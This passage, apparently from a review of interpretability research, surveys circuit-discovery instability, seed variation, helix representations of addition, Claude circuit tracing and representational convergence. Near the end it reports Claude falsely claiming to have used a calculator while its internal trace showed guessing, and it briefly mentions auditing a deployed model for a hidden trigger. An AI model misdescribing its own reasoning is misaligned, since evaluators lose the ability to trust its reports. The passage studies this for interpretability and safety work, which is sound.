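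These totals somewhat exaggerate the disagreement. XOR has only four possible inputs apart from noise, so a circuit can easily get them all right. Méloux and colleagues also count the same algorithm in two places as two explanations. But both candidate algorithms passed the intervention test, so the ambiguity is about which algorithm the network uses as well as where.

They found the same problem in the small final section of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, which contained 3,209 valid circuits. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) extends the question to pretrained language models from three families. It tests every subset of a group of neurons that an interpretability study would report, rather than searching the whole model. When the model's confidence in its answer was low, several subsets were often each enough to produce that answer.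 This was less common when confidence was high.

### Circuits that change with the data and the method

Researchers can't test every circuit in a language model, so discovery methods estimate how much each connection between components contributes to a behaviour, average the estimates over many prompts, and keep the highest-scoring connections. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much the resulting circuits vary. They used GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B on three tasks: identifying who receives an object in a sentence, making a verb agree with its subject, and choosing a year later than a given one.

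One study resampled each dataset 100 times, drawing prompts with replacement, and repeated the circuit search each time. The average Jaccard index between the resulting circuits was 0.561. At that level, two circuits of 100 connections each would share about 72. The index was higher with newly generated datasets (0.790) and with paraphrased prompts (0.799), though the paraphrasing figure leaves out the verb task.

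Part of this variation comes from the model. Exact measurements of each connection's effect in GPT-2 often had a standard deviation across prompts of about half their average. A common fast approximation raised the standard deviation above the average for many connections.

The circuits also varied with the choice of method. For the year task, six of the seven methods tested on the instruction-trained Llama model gave circuits that disagreed with the full model on about 20% of prompts. Yet one of these circuits had an overlap of only 0.086 with the most typical circuit. On the object task, all seven circuits disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts, so their instability may be due more to poor circuits than to competing good explanations.

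Méloux, Portet and Peyrard tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 resamples. They stress that instability does not prove several explanations are equally valid, since a better method or more data might remove some of it. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) supports this point. Its improved scoring method gave circuits that were at least as stable across datasets as the standard method's, and often more stable, but it did not remove the differences between sentence templates. On the verb task, GPT-2's circuits fell into two groups with almost no overlap, which suggests the model handles different templates differently.

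Seemingly irrelevant choices can also change the result. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) found different circuits by changing the names in the prompts or the order in which a search method examined the attention heads.

Mahale measured how such choices affect the conclusions a researcher would report. Mahale ran 15,840 analyses of GPT-2 small on the object task, varying the search method, the way of removing components, the evaluation metric and other settings, with all options taken from published software. A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement of which layers were responsible and how many components were involved.

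Of the 7,561 analyses that produced a circuit, 41% attributed the behaviour to many components in early layers, and 28% to a few components in late layers. Two analyses chosen at random led to different conclusions 73% of the time. Much of this disagreement came from differences in circuit size. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and ignored the part of the conclusion about size, the figure fell to 27%, compared with 38% for random circuits. The circuits therefore contain information about the model, but two competent analysts could still disagree about where the behaviour happens.

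In that study, the random seed only determined which prompts the analysis used, and holding it fixed barely changed the disagreement. A researcher who tested robustness by varying only the seed would have missed almost all of the disagreement.

Circuits with different connections may still do the same thing. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models on a copying task, using words of different frequency. The circuits looked specialised for common or rare words, but connections found with one group of words also helped with the others. In models above 70 million parameters, a core of shared connections recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow two rules that used different components, and the tests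 distinguished them.

Mahale reached the opposite conclusion about the GPT-2 circuits, because two circuits succeeded or failed on the same prompts hardly more often than expected by chance. However, Makou and colleagues changed the words and kept the search method, while Mahale changed the method. Many of Mahale's circuits also had only ten connections, and the smallest were right only about half the time, so they may have been too incomplete to share a mechanism. Given both results, researchers should compare what circuits do before concluding that different connections imply different mechanisms.

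Some newer tools address instability. *CircuitKIT* (2026) repeats each search on three samples of data and reports the overlap. *Certified Circuits* (2026) tests each component on many randomly reduced versions of the data and leaves out borderline components. Across 40 seeds and 100 image categories, its circuits had an average overlap of 0.973. This high overlap shows that the method is repeatable, but a different method could consistently find another circuit.

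### What testing costs

These tests are practical for small networks. The subliminal-learning study ran 1,094 combinations of model, task, trait and seed in about 518 hours of computing on consumer graphics cards, or roughly 28 minutes each. At that rate, 59 runs would take a little over a day on one card. Prompt resampling and most null models require no retraining, so researchers can use them on much larger networks. Barez and colleagues warn that a complete evaluation may still require too many resources for large studies.

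Researchers can save effort by matching the number of runs to the claim. One counterexample can refute a claim that the task requires the pattern. A claim that the pattern usually appears needs a few dozen runs, and a claim that it almost always appears needs many more. Researchers can start with the change most likely to remove the pattern, which for grid cells would have been changing the target encoding.

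### When one network is enough

A finding that does not recur in other networks can still be true of the network studied. Nanda and colleagues explained how one transformer adds modulo 113, and their explanation is still correct even though networks with other architectures add differently. Requiring every finding to recur across seeds would rule out correct explanations of unusual networks.

This defence works when the pattern changes because retraining produces a different network. But if the explanation changes because someone analysed the same network with other prompts or another method, the variation casts doubt on the explanation itself.

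A unique explanation may be unnecessary. Méloux and colleagues, in their study of XOR networks, point out that one can require only that an explanation predict or control behaviour. By that standard, two explanations that make the same predictions for every relevant input and intervention are equally good. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that showing an explanation is useful also requires null models and estimates of uncertainty, and that anyone who wants the network's true algorithm needs evidence that distinguishes it from the alternatives.

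A finding only has to hold for one network when that network is the one in use. If a company wants to know whether its deployed model contains a hidden trigger, it doesn't matter whether training with another seed would have produced the same trigger. The company can skip the tests that involve retraining, but it still needs to compare the result with null models, run ablations, and repeat the analysis with different methods and with prompts like those the model will receive. It also needs to repeat these tests after any further training, which could change the mechanism.

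## From toy models to frontier language models

Researchers can retrain a modular-addition network cheaply and compare it with an algorithm they have worked out on paper. They can do neither with a frontier model, one of the most capable language models of its time. A full training run costs so much that developers normally do only one, and nobody knows in advance which algorithm a model should use to recognise a dangerous request. The training objective covers every kind of text in the training data, so any one skill, such as addition, is a small part of it. Developers also keep some of the data and settings secret.

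### Substitutes for retraining

One substitute is a set of smaller language models trained with several seeds. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added 45 training runs to five existing ones from the Pythia family, giving ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. All the runs used the same code, settings and collection of English documents. The seed determined the initial weights and how the documents were shuffled and packed into training sequences. Each run has 154 checkpoints, or copies of the model saved during training.

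Seeds of the same size mostly reached similar accuracy, but they often gave different answers to individual questions. Van der Wal and colleagues measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

By the end of training, κ was about 0.5. If chance agreement is 25%, as it is for four equally likely options, two seeds gave the same answer to about 62.5% of questions. An explanation of how one small model answers a particular question may therefore not apply to a model trained from another seed, even if the two are equally accurate.

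Two of the ten 410-million-parameter runs were outliers, with sudden jumps in their training error. Even if a pattern appears in all ten seeds of one size, it could be absent from up to 26% of all such runs, at 95% confidence.

Other suites have different gaps. MultiBERTs has 25 seeds, but all are of BERT, an older kind of model that fills in missing words instead of continuing a text. Another suite has ten runs of GPT-2, but they are split between two sizes. A third has ten models with 7 billion parameters, but its creators have not released the checkpoints.

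Researchers can also compare checkpoints from one run, or models whose weights anyone can download.

| Substitute | What it can vary | What it cannot vary |
|---|---|---|
| Small models with several seeds | Initial weights, order of the data | Architecture, data source, size beyond the small models |
| Checkpoints from one run | Amount of training | Seed, since all the checkpoints share one history |
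| A family of open-weight models | Size | Seed, when there is one run per size |
| Models from different developers | Architecture, data, tokeniser, training method | Any one of these alone |

Developers train similar architectures on overlapping text from the internet, so agreement between their models is less independent than it looks. The models still differ in many ways at once, which makes disagreement hard to explain.

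### From circles to helices

Researchers have looked for the circular embeddings of modular-addition networks in much larger models. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, which have 6 to 8 billion parameters, perform ordinary addition of two numbers from 0 to 99. The models answered 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% of the problems correctly, respectively.

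GPT-J's activations for successive numbers repeated with periods of 2, 5 and 10. They also changed steadily along one direction as the numbers grew. Kantamneni and Tegmark combined the two patterns into a generalised helix:

h(a) ≈ C·[a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), …], with T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

Here h(a) is the activity for the number a, and C is a matrix fitted to the data. The list has nine entries, one for the number itself and two for each period. The researchers included the period of 100 in part because people write numbers in base 10, so this part of the description partly reflects their expectations.

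Adding two numbers means adding their angles on each circle. For 36 + 59, the numbers sit at 216 and 324 degrees on the circle with period 10. These angles add up to 540 degrees, or 180 after a full turn, which is where numbers ending in 5 sit. On the circle with period 100, the same numbers sit at 129.6 and 212.4 degrees, which add up to 342, the position of 95. Because 195 shares that position, the straight direction is needed to separate the two.

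To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran the model on a problem with the first number changed. They replaced the activity at that number with the helix's approximation for the original number and measured how much the logit of the original answer rose. The table gives the result at the most effective layer.

| Replacement for the activity | Rise in the original answer's logit |
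|---|---|
| Actual activity for the original number | 8.34 |
| Helix | 7.21 |
| Circles without the straight direction | 6.83 |
| Principal components, as many as the helix has entries | 6.13 |
| Polynomial | 3.09 |

A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no causal effect, so the formula's flexibility alone does not explain the result. The helix also worked well for subtraction, but it did worse than principal components for integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation, so the models probably represent numbers in other ways too.

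Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the models use the Clock algorithm. In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring both helices to the last position in the prompt. The multilayer perceptrons (the layers of ordinary units between attention layers) then build a helix for a + b in layers 14 to 18, and later layers turn it into an answer.

However, they could not isolate how the model builds the new helix. They suspect that it multiplies sines and cosines, the step that distinguishes the Clock from the Pizza. A Pizza network also produces activity at the angle of a + b, so finding that angle does not show which algorithm a language model uses. The helix for a + b also explained less in Llama than in the other two models. Gemma 2 reads numbers one digit at a time, so it must need extra steps. Nikankin and colleagues (2024) argue that language models do arithmetic with many rules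 of thumb, carried out by specific neurons, rather than with a single algorithm.

### Addition in Claude

Anthropic's researchers used a different tool to examine addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. Their 2025 paper *Circuit Tracing* describes how to build a replacement model by swapping the multilayer perceptrons for a more interpretable component, a cross-layer transcoder. The transcoder is trained to approximate the perceptrons' output using sparse features. Researchers can then trace which features influence which others on a given prompt.

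For 36 + 59, the trace had two parallel paths. One estimated the sum, adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 to get a number near 92. The other found the last digit, using a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, which led to features for answers ending in 5. Together the paths gave 95.

The last-digit feature was also active in texts that never mention addition. One was a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to predict the year of publication. The journal was founded in 1960, so volume 36 came out in 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998, as expected. Modular-addition networks could not have shown this reuse, because they have only one task.

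Both accounts include information about last digits and rough size. But the helix account describes rotation, while the Claude account describes something closer to looking up an entry in a table. The models may differ, but the tools may also produce part of the difference, since fitting a helix describes activity as a smooth curve, while sparse features divide the same activity into separate cases. Several features that each respond to one last digit could together cover a circle. Applying both methods to one model would help separate these explanations.

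Claude's explanation matched neither account. When asked how it had reached 95, Claude described the method taught in school of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, but the trace showed no sign of that method.

### What makes the number patterns appear

Periodic patterns alone are weak evidence that a network has learned a way to calculate. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found strong periods of 2, 5 and 10 in every language model they examined and in older word embeddings. They found the same periods in a list of how often each number occurs in the training text, with no network involved. People probably write round numbers more often, which would be enough to create the pattern.

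Fu and colleagues therefore asked whether a linear classifier could predict a number's last digit from its embedding. They trained models of about 300 million parameters on the same 10 billion tokens of web text and scored the classifier with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Every row of the table has the periodic pattern.

| Source of the number representation | κ for the last digit |
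|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.85 |
| Gated DeltaNet, a newer recurrent network | 0.78 |
| word2vec, an older word-embedding method | 0.29 |
| LSTM | About 0 |
| Frequency of each number in the text | About 0 |

The periodic pattern depends only on the average embedding for each last digit, while the classifier also depends on how much the embeddings vary around those averages. Suppose a number's embedding is a single value, the sum of its last digit and the number formed by the digits before it. Then 17, 26 and 35 all have the embedding 8, so their last digits can't be recovered from it. But across the numbers from 0 to 999, the embeddings of numbers ending in 7 still average exactly one more than those of numbers ending in 6. The pattern with period 10 is therefore as strong as if the embedding were the last digit alone.

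Fu and colleagues changed the training text to test what the transformer learned from. When they replaced every number with one drawn at random from the overall frequencies, the periodic pattern remained but κ fell to chance. When they swapped whole sequences of numbers between documents, which broke the link between numbers and the surrounding words, κ fell to 0.29. When they allowed only one number per training sequence, κ was 0.45. The digits were therefore readable partly because of the words around a number and partly because of other numbers nearby.

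Architecture and optimiser mattered too. The LSTM could learn readable digits after Fu and colleagues added residual connections, which let information skip layers. The optimiser Muon gave a higher κ than AdamW for the transformer, but a slightly lower one for Mamba-2, another recurrent network.

They also trained transformers on addition alone, and the outcome depended on how the tokeniser divided numbers. In problems with up to nine digits, it split long numbers into groups of three digits. Each group in the answer is the sum of two groups and any carry, modulo 1,000, so the task includes modular addition. The networks developed readable patterns with periods of 2, 5 and 10 under both optimisers. In problems with up to three digits, every number was a single token, so the task involved no modular addition. The representations varied with the optimiser and seed, and the classifier stayed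 near chance.

The periods depended on the number base. Networks trained in base 15 developed readable patterns with periods of 3, 5 and 15, while those trained in base 16 developed none. The main addition experiments used only two seeds per optimiser, so they could have missed rarer outcomes. But the result resembles the grid-cell sweep, where the form of the answer also determined whether the familiar pattern appeared.

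Circular number representations reappear in language models, but decimal notation and the tokeniser strongly influence their form. Toy networks that add modulo a prime have no such notation to favour particular frequencies. A classifier shows only that information is available, so Kantamneni and Tegmark's replacement experiments are better evidence that a model uses its circular representations to add.

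### Whether large models converge

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that networks trained on different data, including text and images, are converging on one statistical model of reality, which would extend their agreement far beyond numbers. They argued that the more tasks a model has to solve, the fewer representations will work for all of them. They also showed that, in an idealised setting, the similarity between the representations of two events would match how often those events occur together, compared with chance. However, they accepted that some information exists only in images or only in text.

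Their main experiment used 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. For each pair, they found the nearest neighbours of the image in a vision model and of the caption in a language model, then measured the overlap:

Overlap = (1/n)·Σᵢ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

N_A(i) and N_B(i) are the k nearest neighbours of item i in the two models, and n is the number of items. Better language models had more overlap with vision models, but the overlap was modest. For one pair of models with k = 10, it was 0.135, compared with about 0.01 by chance. This means the two models shared, on average, between one and two of an item's ten nearest neighbours.

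In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) added a null model by shuffling which caption belonged to which image and recalculating the scores. Some measures gave high scores even for shuffled pairs, especially centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the similarities between all pairs of items. Chance scores rose with model width. They also rose with depth, because researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, and deeper models have more pairs.

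To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues calculated

Calibrated score = max[(s − τ) / (1 − τ), 0]

where s is the real score and τ is a threshold that shuffled pairs rarely exceed. Suppose a small model scores 0.30 with a threshold of 0.20, and a large one scores 0.40 with a threshold of 0.32. The calibrated scores are 0.125 and 0.118, so the apparent gain disappears.

Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, calibration reduced the correlation between CKA and language ability from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation between neighbour overlap and language ability stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that models converge on which items are close together, but not on the overall geometry. However, the CKA correlation of 0.45 is still not close to zero.

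*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) also questioned the neighbour result. With only 1,024 items, two models can agree on an item's neighbours because the set contains nothing closer. When Koepke and colleagues searched among 15 million items, the overlap between text and image models fell from 0.135 to 0.008, while pairs of text models or pairs of image models kept an overlap of 0.35 to 0.62. Text and image models still agreed on broader neighbourhoods containing 1% of the items, which suggests that they share categories but arrange the members differently. The link with ability also levelled off for recent language models when Koepke and colleagues measured ability with reasoning and knowledge tests.

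The newest reply, *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026), attributes much of the dispute to the choice of measure. Squaring every distance, for example, leaves each item's nearest neighbours unchanged but can lower CKA. Shi and colleagues also found that calibrating the best score over all layers can itself remove a trend. For one family of language models, it changed the correlation between score and model size from 0.68 to −0.85. At a fixed middle or final layer, the calibrated trend kept its original direction, so they consider convergence in overall geometry an open question.

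Shi and colleagues argue that the drop in neighbour overlap comes at least partly from comparing items at shorter distances, since ten neighbours cover a much smaller area among 15 million items than among 1,024. This is correct, but increasing the number of items reduced overlap far less between models that used the same kind of data. The drop is therefore good evidence that text and image models differ in fine detail.

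Shi and colleagues also examined *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), which distinguishes shared relations from shared distances. Its evidence for agreement beyond local neighbourhoods comes from minimum spanning trees, the shortest networks of links that connect all the items. In their tests, about 88% of the links shared by two models' trees joined an item to its nearest neighbour, so comparing the trees mostly repeated the local comparison.

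For findings about language models, agreement between language models matters more than agreement with vision models. Koepke and colleagues compared six language models on detailed image captions. Within each category of image, the models ranked the similarities between captions in nearly the same order, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. Their geometries agree closely, but the models learned from overlapping text, and two networks with the same geometry can still compute their answers differently.

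*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but reports no consensus on what the models are converging towards. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) adds the conceptual objection that matching activity might reflect a spurious correlation unless researchers can say what it represents. It suggests analysing how a system uses a representation in a task.

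### Shared features and circuits

Evidence about individual mechanisms more directly supports transferring a finding from one model to another. Barez and colleagues judge that recurring features, attention patterns and circuits support weak universality, while the case for strong universality relies mostly on similarity measures that recent work has found fragile.

One recurring mechanism is the induction head, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and helps the model repeat what came next. Tigges and colleagues (2024), as cited by Van der Wal and colleagues, found that induction heads and several other circuits formed in Pythia models of different sizes after similar amounts of training, between 2 and 10 billion tokens. Dravid and colleagues (2023) found units that responded to the same concepts in vision models with different architectures and training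 tasks.

Fu and colleagues surveyed models with 124 million to 671 billion parameters. Classifiers could almost perfectly read whether a number was even and its remainder after division by 5 or 10. The null models are informative because the LSTM and the raw frequencies had the periodic pattern, but classifiers could not read the digits from them. Matching sparse-autoencoder features across language models needs a similar control, because even two autoencoders trained on the same model can learn different features.

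### What toy models contribute

The number studies support both sides of the argument about toy models. Kantamneni and Tegmark took the Clock from work on one-layer networks and used it to decide what to look for in models with billions of parameters. Without the toy result, they would have had many more possible mechanisms to search. Their experiments confirmed some parts of the Clock hypothesis and left others open.

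Researchers can also check their tools on well-understood networks. In *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*, the interpretability company Goodfire trained cross-layer transcoders on GPT-2 Small and tested them on the task of choosing a year later than a given one, because earlier researchers had already worked out the circuit. Claude has no known circuit to check against in this way. A tool that fails on a known circuit is hard to trust on an unknown one, although success on GPT-2 does not guarantee success on a much larger model.

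Sceptics can reply that toy networks have clean structure because their tasks are clean. Fu and colleagues' experiments partly support this. Modular addition makes numbers wrap around, and so does addition over several tokens. The circles with decimal periods did not appear when the problem fitted into single tokens, where ordinary addition left the network free to use other representations. A language model also has to use numbers as dates, prices and page references, so a description that is complete for addition may omit most of what the model represents. Toy results are therefore useful as hypotheses, but each detail must be tested again in the larger model.

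### Interpretability evidence in the laboratories

Developers can examine the internals of models that outsiders can only query. Besides addition, Anthropic's study of Claude 3.5 Haiku covered behaviours that matter for safety, such as refusing harmful requests and inventing facts. The researchers traced 200 harmful requests to look for mechanisms that recur across prompts, and found several dozen features that consistently influenced the model's refusals. This is replication within one model, and does not show that another developer's model, or Claude trained again, would refuse in the same way.

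A study of why Claude invents facts shows how interventions can support part of an explanation. Features for declining to answer seemed to be active by default, and features for familiar people seemed to suppress them. When the researchers strengthened the "known answer" features during a question about an invented person, Claude named a sport that he supposedly played. But strengthening the "unknown name" features did not make Claude decline a question about the basketball player Michael Jordan. Many interventions also had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity, which led the researchers to conclude that they had found only part of the mechanism.

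The same study found that a model's written reasoning can misdescribe its calculation. When asked for the cosine of a large number, Claude claimed to have used a calculator, although it had none. The trace of its internal computation suggested that it was guessing. An evaluator could not have learned this from the written answer alone, but one who knew that Claude had no calculator could have told that the claim was false.

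A safety assessment often needs to compare internal evidence with what an evaluator could learn from the model's behaviour alone. Barez and colleagues report a test by Karvonen and colleagues (2026) in which AI agents tried to predict how a model would behave if its situation were different. Tools that read the model's activations gave the agents no advantage over reading transcripts. Li and colleagues (2026) found that standard tests of tools that describe activations in words can be solved without access to the activations, so a tool can score well without revealing anything about the model's internals.
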